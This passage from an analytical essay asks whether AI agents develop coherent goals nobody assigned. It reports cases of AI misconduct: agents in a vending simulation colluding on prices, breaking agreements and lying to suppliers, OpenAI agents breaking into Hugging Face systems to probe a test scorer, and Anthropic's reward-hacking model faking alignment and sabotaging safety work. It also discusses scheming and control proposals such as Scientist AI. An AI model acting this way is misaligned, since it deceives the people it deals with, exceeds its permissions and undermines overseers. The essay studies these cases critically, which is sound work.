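The hopeful argument depends on coherence, and recent work directly measures a version of it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second after the first. Brown and Young then put every possible pair of 24 objects into new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. Some of the objects had shapes or a colour that no agent had met in training.

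Training had not rewarded any particular choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the choices could have been a muddle. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent picks A over B with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is the sigmoid function from the locked-door example. Under it, an agent that picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and the ring over a diamond 73% of the time, must pick the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that also preferred the diamond to the cross. The researchers worked out the scores from three quarters of the data and used them to predict the rest. They correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs.

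These agents could not reflect, yet they were more coherent than their tasks demanded, contrary to the previous section's argument that training makes a system only as coherent as its tasks require. Judging by their scores, they favoured objects that resembled their training goals, especially in shape. This may explain their coherence, because a single scale of resemblance is enough to produce a consistent ranking. Agents that had learned two goals in turn still valued features of the first, although the second stage of training gave no reward for them. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once.

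Consistent choices alone are weak evidence of agency. An iron nail between two magnets always moves towards the stronger one, so it would pass the same test of consistency. Unlike the nail, these agents also find their way through mazes they have never seen.

But each maze is an 8 × 8 grid, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and nothing an agent does in one maze affects the next. An optimist can fairly object that ranking 24 objects that differ only in colour and shape is easy. When the drug designer has to weigh mice against safety, resemblance to a training goal may give no clear answer, and perhaps only reflection could. No experiment in a maze can rule that out, but the optimist would still have to explain why reflection is necessary in the laboratory when it was not in the maze.

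## Can a system be good at philosophy and still be a tool?

The networks that play Sokoban or run mazes pursue targets without any philosophical skill. If philosophical skill and agency are separate, it should also be possible for a system to handle ethical questions well and pursue nothing. The hopeful argument doesn't rule this out, since its premise is only that long-range goals require reflection, not that reflection produces them. But if an engineer can turn such a system into an agent without changing its philosophical ability, something other than that ability determines whether a system is a tool.

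### A model that only continues text

The closest existing example is a language model that has had only pretraining. Given the first half of a careful essay on whether doctors may help patients to die, a good model will write a plausible second half, with objections and replies, without trying to persuade anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to match its data has no preference, but it gains one if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight of another. By this test, a model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed.

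It is less clear that the model is good at philosophy. If the essay opens like an angry letter to a newspaper, the model will continue in that style and defend whichever conclusion the opening favours. It can produce good arguments, but its training did not make it favour them over bad ones that people are just as likely to write. A better test would be a system that tries to work out which claims are true and still has no goals.

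### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is an early proposal for keeping very capable AI systems as tools. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a contract or predicting whether a molecule is toxic, and then stops. Some services develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from a general AI, although no single service would have a plan for the world.

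Philosophy could be divided up in the same way. An ethics committee considering a drug trial could use one service to find the strongest objections and another to check whether the replies contradict each other, then decide for itself. So high ability doesn't require one general agent, but people might still build one, or connect the services so that together they behave like one. Bengio and colleagues also think narrow agents could be safe, and give robotic equipment for drug discovery as an example of a suitably limited domain. But they warn that narrow systems might collude.

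### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and his colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, which are the ways it can act on the world. Bengio wants to build a system, *Scientist AI*, that would be intelligent and have broad knowledge but no goals, and would only report probabilities.

It has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, in order to explain the data. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

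P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The Scientist AI gives a theory more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Suppose two theories about a new drug do equally well on both counts. Under the first, the drug never damages the liver, and under the second, it damages the liver in 30% of patients. The Scientist AI would put a patient's risk of liver damage at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. An ordinary neural network might settle on the first theory and report no risk.

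The system also has to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. The Scientist AI would treat the truth of X as one possible cause of the statement, alongside others such as the writer's wish to sell something.

The system could still develop goals. If developers rewarded it for accuracy over many years, it might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore train it on fixed data, so that the effects of its answers cannot influence its training. It also keeps no memory between questions, which makes following a plan harder for it.

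Another problem is that a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose donors will back whichever candidate the system predicts will win, and their money will decide the election. Either prediction, "she will win" or "she will lose", would then be accurate, so the system could choose the winner by choosing its answer. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

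A theory might also contain hidden instructions to pursue some goal. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely because every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its initial weight. Ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start, even if the theory lost no accuracy. They acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent, and doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This is a real difficulty, because a very capable predictor's answers affect the world it is predicting. Users could ask it about a world in which nobody reads its answers, but that helps only if they want to know about that world.

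### The 2026 safety case

In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched to develop the Scientist AI, announced a mathematical argument for the system's safety. The central requirement is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). If the larger system has to search for information or use a tool, it does so through separate code that people can inspect. A guardrail withholds answers that seem too risky.

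The full argument is in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It asks how likely training is to produce a predictor that would cause some specified harm even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band do about equally well on the training objective. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

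where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users would require it to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 messages in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

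But the errors may not be independent. A predictor that failed to understand how slow manipulation harms people might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous. They have to assume that it is rare and that training doesn't favour it. They also say that nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small.

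The safety case is theoretical progress. It sets out what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also excludes deliberate misuse, harm from honest mistakes, and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor. LawZero now has money for the next stage. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the C$300 million will help pay for researchers and computing power.

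### What such a system could do in ethics

A Scientist AI could help a moral philosopher by explaining why people hold the views they do, tracing what follows from a principle, and predicting how a policy would affect the people it covers. It may not be able to tell which principle is right. Bengio and colleagues would have the system record "torture is wrong" as something a particular person said, because everyone can agree on whether the person said it. If moral claims are true or false, they don't guarantee that the system would reach the moral truth. They also leave it to people to decide which harms the guardrail should prevent.

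If the Scientist AI works, it would show that a system can reason about values without having any. It would have no values of its own to reflect on, but it could still do much of what an adviser on medical ethics does. For example, it could point out that a hospital's rules on consent conflict with its rules on emergencies, without wanting the hospital to change either.

LawZero's design principle is that a system can have understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" without any preference about how the world should go. The pretrained model is some evidence for this, although its understanding is uneven. Nobody has yet tested the principle on a system as capable as the one LawZero hopes to build.

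### How the same model becomes an agent

Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could make the Scientist AI part of an agent even if the AI itself has no goals. The user would only need to write a program that repeatedly queries the AI about what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and includes the result in the next query.

The drug designer became an agent in much the same way, when the chemist put it in a loop. With a pretrained language model, the loop would work as follows.

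1. The program writes a goal at the top of a page, such as delivering a compound fit for animal trials by March, and lists the tools available.
2. The model continues the page with what a competent chemist would do next, such as ordering a synthesis.
3. The program recognises the order and sends it to the laboratory.
4. The program adds the laboratory's result to the page, saves a note for later and has the model continue again.

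The system is now an agent, but the model's parameters haven't changed, so the model would write the same essay on assisted dying as before if given the same opening. Replacing it with a model much better or much worse at ethics would not change the loop. The better model might write a fine essay on animal suffering and still order the mice, particularly if nothing in the text raised the question.

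Both the hopeful argument and the reply to it therefore need correcting. In the reply, agency comes from reinforcement learning on tasks, but a loop can produce some agency without it. How far the system gets depends on how well the model plans and recovers from mistakes, and training on tasks can improve both. Still, avoiding reinforcement learning would not ensure that the model stayed a tool.

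### Goals borrowed from human text

The loop works because the model was trained on so much writing about people pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues point out that human writers are agents, so a model that learns to imitate them is imitating agents. The model may infer from a text what kind of person wrote it and what that person wants, even if nobody has stated it. If the text reads like the diary of an ambitious chemist whose rival is about to publish, the likely next entry may involve cutting corners. This is harmless in a story, but the program running the loop might carry it out.

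A model could borrow its goals from people, which is a problem for the second line of the hopeful argument. Human writing describes many people who reflected, settled on an ambition and pursued it for decades. A model could copy the ambition without repeating the reflection, just as an apprentice can adopt a master's standards without knowing the reasons for them.

There is good reason to doubt that pretraining alone gives a model one stable set of aims. The model will play a monk on one page and a smuggler on the next, so an ambition it copies may belong to the character and disappear with the page. This is less reassurance that the model will stay a tool once developers train it to play the same character everywhere and a program keeps the character's plans in memory. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a theory of AI assistants as characters that training selects, leaves open whether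 a model might also have sources of agency outside its Assistant character.

Seth Herd, who writes about the alignment of language-model agents, lists seven sources of goals in such systems, including human text, later training, and the developer's instructions. An agent may also reach new goals in its written reasoning, for instance by concluding that it should hide something from people. An agent that keeps learning may also reinterpret a goal it already has. If it comes to believe that some AI agents are persons, the same instruction to protect persons will lead it to act differently.

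In that last case, weak philosophy could make an agent more dangerous. What counts as a person is an open philosophical question, and an agent that handles such questions badly might adopt a poor answer and act on it competently.

Herd thinks that so many competing goals make an agent's long-term behaviour hard to predict, which gives some support to optimists who expect incoherence. He also observes that language models have mostly followed their instructions. He links this to their fairly mild training at the time, so their record is less reassuring about models that developers train harder.

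### Would people leave a tool as a tool?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that even a safe and useful tool would come under pressure to become an agent.

1. A tool gives advice, and a person has to decide what to do and then do it.
2. An agent acts for itself, so it is faster and cheaper wherever waiting for a person is costly.
3. Agents can also become better at thinking, because learning involves choices about which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem.
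4. A system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that passively receives data and questions.
5. So people who compete with one another will tend to choose agents, or turn their tools into agents.

The third step extends this point beyond labour costs. A chemist might accept slower orders in return for a safer system, but would find it harder to give up better predictions. A system that chooses its own experiments may learn what makes a compound toxic long before one that waits for data.

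The best reply is that choosing experiments doesn't require a preference about how the world should go. Bengio and colleagues allow separate code to search databases, run simulations and use other tools, but they say any learned part that chooses these steps should be judged by how much it improves the predictor's accuracy. Such a system could choose the most informative toxicity test without any preference about whether the drug reaches the market. Similarly, one of Drexler's services could plan a single set of experiments, report and stop.

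This reply weakens steps 3 and 4 much more than step 2. A company that wants a drug by March wants more than accurate predictions, and it can save time by letting a system place the orders. Bengio and colleagues would assign that work to code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check each action for likely harm. The whole system would then be an agent, though its goal would be easier to see and its predictor would not aim for any particular result. They leave the design of such an agent to later work, so nobody knows whether it could compete with one trained directly on results.

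Competition may also be weaker than Gwern assumes, because laws, insurers and customers can make agents more expensive to use. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call for global coordination for this reason, and hope that countries will agree on limits more easily if safer systems can deliver many of the same benefits. None of these pressures depends on how well the AI does philosophy. A company deciding whether to let its drug-design AI place orders will care about missed deadlines and failed syntheses, and a system that is poor at ethics may cause few of either.

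## Do language-model agents trained on long tasks pursue coherent goals?

Language-model agents now do work much closer to the drug designer's than running a maze is, and their record is the best evidence of what training on long tasks produces. Sticking to an assigned task is easy to confuse with pursuing an end that nobody assigned, but an agent can do the first without the second, just as a removal man can get a piano up five flights of stairs without having any plans for it afterwards.

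### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of work on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve is

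P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the sigmoid function from the locked-door example, applied to the logarithm of time. With a horizon of 16 hours and β equal to 1, an agent would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 94% of one-hour tasks.

The table shows how much the horizon has changed since early 2025. The values for the three older models come from METR's January update (METR, 2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the value for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

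| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The three older values predate that correction, but the change is small compared with the intervals. A METR staff member called the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy".

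The highest values in the table are based on few hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five by January and estimated the times for the rest.

Each doubling of the time horizon also may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the rise from one hour to 16 is above that range, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

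Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### Skill or persistence?

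A 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so it doesn't mean that an agent kept pursuing a goal for 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. When an agent fails a difficult task, it may lack a skill or it may have lost track of what it was doing.

Still, METR chose tasks that require some persistence, which an agent as easily distracted as Jeremy, the student in Korsgaard's example, would not finish. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

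On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If agents mostly failed by losing track of the goal at random, mixed results should be more common. Consistent failure on particular tasks looks more like a missing skill, although a task could also make an agent lose track of the goal in the same way every time.

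Agents do worse in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. It varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run requires patience and steady attention to one target, so the high rate there suggests that lack of persistence isn't agents' main problem.

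In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam makes a harsher comparison, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He estimates about nine minutes from Google's data on its internal work and 16 from OpenAI's, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests. In METR's tests, the length for Mythos Preview was about four hours at the same success rate.

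These gaps are a good reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's curve as a measure of all work. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that its human times are based on a capable newcomer. An employee who knows the project may need much less time for the same task, so the horizon would be shorter if measured by that employee's time.

Failures on long tasks support the hopeful argument, that AI weak at philosophy would stay a tool, less than they seem to. An agent that fails at half its long assignments may still have spent hours pursuing them. The failures would support the argument only if they occurred where a task calls for reflection on values, and finding a fault in a server doesn't obviously call for any.

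### A year in the vending business

Running a business tests persistence differently because the work is never finished. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation, built by the safety-testing company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and haggles with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The record of a year is many millions of tokens long, tokens being the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. The score is an average over five runs.

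In summer 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulated contest in which three models competed at vending on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models soon began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

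A model's earnings against rivals depend on who the rivals are, so this figure isn't comparable with scores from solo runs. But to finish a year ahead, an agent has to keep the machine stocked, remember what it owes and avoid undoing its earlier work. Opus 5's promises did not match its prices, but both helped it win, and an observer could have predicted much of its behavior by assuming that its goal was to make money.

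Andon Labs asked the models to run a profitable business. Lying to a supplier is a means to profit, though one Opus 5 had no permission to use. The behaviour is unpleasant, but it isn't evidence of a goal that nobody assigned. Any account of what AI agents "want" has to distinguish unauthorised means from unassigned goals. A courier who speeds to deliver a parcel on time is still trying to deliver it. If he keeps speeding after the parcel has arrived, because he has come to like it, he has acquired a goal that his employer never gave him.

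### An interest in the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's scorer worked.

This motive closely fits the reply to the hopeful argument. A model trained on thousands of automatically graded tasks has had thousands of chances to gain from finding out what the grader checks. Reward would strengthen its curiosity about the grader, just as it strengthens fetching the key. If anything, the motive suggests that the agents never asked whether a score was worth an intrusion, and nothing about it suggests that they had examined their values and concluded that scorers matter.

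Whether it was an unassigned end is harder to say. Greenblatt's summary under the same title describes a sustained effort to get the scorer to accept cheats, which makes knowledge of the scorer a means to passing. Someone had given the agents a test, and they may have thought that passing it was the assignment. If so, they resemble the courier who speeds to make his delivery. Or training may have left them with a lasting desire for high scores, which this test triggered. In that case, they resemble the courier who has come to like speed.

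Researchers could test whether an agent's interest in scoring is separate from its interest in the task. They could give agents a job with no sign of a scorer, or tell them that nobody will grade the result, and see whether they still look for a scorer. If an agent has finished the work honestly and keeps investigating how it will be marked, the two interests are separate.

Evidence about the agents' motives is still thin. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so what an agent wrote is not always a reliable record of what it did. OpenAI had reported a different motive for the break-in, saying the agents were after the solutions to the test. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, including what motivated them and how training and deployment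 produced those motives. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

If the agents cared only about the scorer, they would have no stake in what happened after the score was in, much like the wanton addict who wants only his next dose. This fair reading limits what the incident shows about long-range goals, but it doesn't make the agents tool-like during the test.

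### When learning to cheat changes other behaviour

The strongest experimental evidence that training can produce goals nobody assigned comes from a study of *reward hacking* that Anthropic published in November 2025. Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the grader without doing the task. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They also tested its behavior in unrelated situations.

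As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other situations. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning privately about other ones, cooperated with people who had harmful purposes, and sabotaged AI safety work. No grader had rewarded any of this. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but much less of the other misbehaviour followed.

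This last result is evidence against a simple version of the reply, in which reward alone shapes the model's goals. If that were true, a sentence about whether cheating was allowed should have made little difference, since the reward was the same. A better explanation combines reinforcement learning with the goals that models learn from human text. Human writing contains many characters who cheat, and they tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training that rewards a model for cheating may make it more like such a character, unless the instructions include a more innocent explanation for the cheating. The model can change in this way without reflecting on its values.

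The study is weaker evidence of *coherent* goals. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A single firm goal would have shown up in both settings, unless the model was hiding it in one of them. The researchers also chose tasks open to cheating and gave the model the relevant knowledge, so the experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens by accident.

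*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, because a system with bad aims may benefit from appearing helpful. Judging a system's aims therefore also requires internal evidence, of the kind Bush and colleagues found in the Sokoban network.

### Errors that agree and errors that scatter

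The best recent case against coherent goals comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which asks what kind of mistakes AI systems make. If a model answers the same multiple-choice question about a drug ten times and chooses the same wrong option every time, the error is *bias*. If its answers scatter over the options, the error is *variance*. The two add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance

The paper defines *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. A model whose failures come mostly from bias consistently pursues the wrong target, which is how people usually picture a misaligned AI. If the failures come mostly from variance, no target explains them, and the resulting harm will look more like an industrial accident.

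Failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting, even after the researchers allowed for task difficulty. Model size had a less consistent effect. In several settings larger models failed more incoherently than smaller ones, and in a synthetic environment variance came to account for nearly all of the error as models grew. A single wrong goal may therefore explain the fewest failures in long tasks and large models, the cases people worry about most.

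This does support the optimist's picture of a jumble of impulses, but incoherence is the share of error due to variance, not the amount of error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, for a total error of 0.20 and an incoherence of 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03 has an incoherence of 75%, yet its total error is only 0.04 and its answers vary less than the small model's. An agent can therefore become more reliable at its assigned task while its few remaining failures become less coherent.

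The measure can also mislead about rare misbehaviour. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 95 runs out of 100 and skilfully sabotages it in the other five. If sabotage scores 1 and proper work scores 0, the average is 0.05, so the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The incoherence is therefore 95%, even though the agent may have pursued sabotage very consistently within each of the five bad runs. An operator running a thousand copies of the agent would see about 50 such runs.

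So a system can behave differently from run to run and still pursue a goal consistently within each one. This is especially relevant to language models, which can play a different character in each run. The hopeful argument depends on the system being unable to pursue a goal long enough to matter, and high variance between runs doesn't establish that.

The theory behind the paper's title fits the hopeful argument less well than the paper's data do. In his *hot mess theory of intelligence*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggests that things become less coherent as they become more intelligent, and that people are incoherent too. People are also the best example we have of creatures that reflect on their values. If he is right, the ability to reflect doesn't reliably produce coherence, while an insect with no such ability may be quite single-minded. According to line 2 of the hopeful argument, coherent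 long-range goals arise only through reflection. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, the simplest creatures would be the obvious place to look for counterexamples to the part about coherence, though they may not have long-range goals.

### Ability that goes unused

METR's time horizon can't distinguish an agent that is unable to do a task from one that doesn't try very hard. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure that can. They define goal-directedness as a model's use of its abilities towards a given goal. They measure how well a model performs the parts of a task separately, estimate how well it should do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare this estimate with its actual performance.

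For example, the drug designer can estimate a compound's toxicity accurately if it repeats the test often enough, and it can pick the best of ten compounds when given the true figures. Together these abilities might imply that it should find the best compound in 80% of trials. If it stops after a couple of tests per compound and finds the best one in only 60%, the 20-point gap comes from ability it didn't use.

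Everitt and colleagues tested models on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This is evidence for the optimist's view about persistence in assigned tasks, because it concerns effort and can't be explained by missing skills. It is uncertain how much weight the result deserves. The models date from early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon was near the frontier, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks. The gap between how models perform on the parts of a task and on the whole might also have a cause other than low effort, such as difficulty keeping track of several steps at once, though the evaluation tries to allow for that by testing the parts.

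Unused ability can also be a good sign. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, because they forbid some means regardless of the goal. An agent in the vending contest that could have lied to its suppliers but chose not to would have left some of its ability unused. Opus 5 came closer to full goal-directedness because it had little regard for its own agreements. A low score on such a test could therefore reflect restraint, indifference or confusion, and someone would have to examine the runs closely to know which. None of these requires the agent to have reflected on its values, since training can instil restraint as well as ambition.

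### Do better philosophers make more persistent agents?

If the hopeful argument were right, then among models of similar scientific skill, those worse at philosophy should be less agent-like. No study appears to have tested this by comparing philosophical ability with agency across models.

METR's November update is the closest evidence, because it covers both long technical tasks and philosophical judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, although they rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, the best designs were clearly below the bar.

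This gives the optimist some encouragement, because agents seem to be weakest where the purpose of the work is left partly to them. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to thinking about ends than fixing a server is. But METR measured the quality of the agents' judgement, not their persistence. An agent that chooses a research question badly may still pursue it for days.

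Comparing existing scores would not settle whether philosophical skill makes agents more persistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August 2026, just after winning the vending contest. Philosophical skill could have made it more persistent, but both could also rise with general ability, as skill at rating arguments seems to. If, across many models, general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with philosophical skill and 0.8 with persistence, then philosophical skill and persistence would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, even with no other connection between them. In that case, only a correlation above 0.72 would count in favour of the hopeful argument.

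A better experiment would change one ability at a time. Researchers could take two copies of the same model and train one further on rating and writing philosophical arguments and the other on long technical tasks. They could then measure how much of its ability each copy leaves unused, with a test like Everitt's, have each run a business for a simulated year, and watch what each does when an assignment ends and nobody gives it another. If the reply is right, task training will increase persistence regardless of how it affects the model's ability at philosophy. The idle period is a harder test of the hopeful argument, because an agent that was poor at philosophy but still pursued a consistent aim of its own would be a direct counterexample.

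## Where would goals that outlast the task come from?

An agent that finished its assignment and then started its own project would need a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about what happens after the episode ends, when reward no longer counts. The optimist's case is strongest here, because training on tasks can explain why the drug designer keeps working until the compound is ready, but not so easily why it would care about anything a year later. If only reflection on values can extend a goal beyond the episode, an AI that reflects badly should stop when it finishes its task.

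### How far reward reaches

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith defines an episode as the stretch of time that training can punish a model for ignoring. If a company trains a model from January to June, training can't punish it for ignoring what happens in August, because nobody is adjusting its parameters by then. The episode therefore lasts six months at most. It is usually far shorter, because developers score each attempt soon after it ends.

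Training also works against a beyond-episode goal that reduces reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. If its goal is for somebody to solve the problem eventually, it might spend the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the century. The letter earns no reward, so training weakens whatever led the model to write it.

Training doesn't penalise a beyond-episode goal if pursuing it never reduces reward within the episode. Suppose that collecting coins now never reduces the number available later. Then a model that wants as many coins as possible within a ten-minute episode acts just like one that wants as many as possible for ever. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't directly favour either goal.

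Developers can also misjudge where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always taking earns 100 points and always giving earns 990. If each day is a separate episode, training should teach the agent to take the point, and basic policy-gradient training does. But Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning sometimes produced agents that gave almost 90% of the time in a similar game, even though the algorithm ignored rewards on later days. An agent that had given the day before started the new day with 10 points, and if it gave again, those points raised its running average of the reward for giving. The agents learned to give up points today for more points tomorrow without reflecting on their goals.

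### What the coin collector "really wants"

Carlsmith's gold-coin model shows how reflection might extend a goal. None of the model's original impulses specifies a time frame, and it adopts the goal of maximizing coins over all time only when it tries to organize those impulses.

Some people, known as longtermists, have reasoned their way to acting for the sake of the next trillion years, which is a precedent for AI acquiring goals that outlast its task. Evolution cannot have selected them for caring about a future that distant, because it has been running for only a few billion years.

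Carlsmith doubts that this tells us much about what AI systems will do. Many people do difficult intellectual work without ever sorting through their drives. Those who do reflect often keep short-term aims. A woman might think hard about her life and conclude that she should spend more evenings with her children. Carlsmith worries that AI alignment researchers, many of whom are longtermists, assume that any rational mind would reach the same view they did.

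The first of these doubts helps the optimist's case, because it makes an AI that is strong at science and poor at reflection more plausible. The second helps less, because it suggests that reflection often fails to produce long-range goals, whereas the optimist's argument depends on nothing else producing them.

The story also doesn't explain why the model would adopt a goal that covers coins in the year 3000. The model's impulses don't favour that goal over "Collect whatever coins I can see", which would organise them just as well, so something else must lead the model to the larger goal.

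### Values that grow simpler

Richard Ngo suggests in *Value systematization* that goals that outlast the task might come from a preference for simpler values. He uses the term for a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Physicists did something similar with their beliefs when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example in ethics is the utilitarian, who starts with much the same moral intuitions as other people and ends up caring mainly about maximising welfare. A broad value like this settles cases where the earlier values conflicted or didn't apply. It also has no obvious limit in time, since it covers welfare in the year 3000 too.

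Ngo thinks that *conservatism*, the tendency to keep existing values, limits the process. People strongly prefer simplicity in their morality but hardly at all in their taste in food. He expects AI systems to be more conservative than people, because brains have far less capacity and data than large neural networks and so have more need for simplicity.

Simplifying an AI's values could have good or bad results. A system that valued obedience and human morality might merge them into the goal of doing what its user would have wanted under ideal conditions. A system that valued appearing trustworthy and forming emotional bonds with users might merge them into the goal of gaining influence over people. Simplification can also narrow a goal. If a system values resources in general and developers then train it only where money is the resource, it may end up valuing only money.

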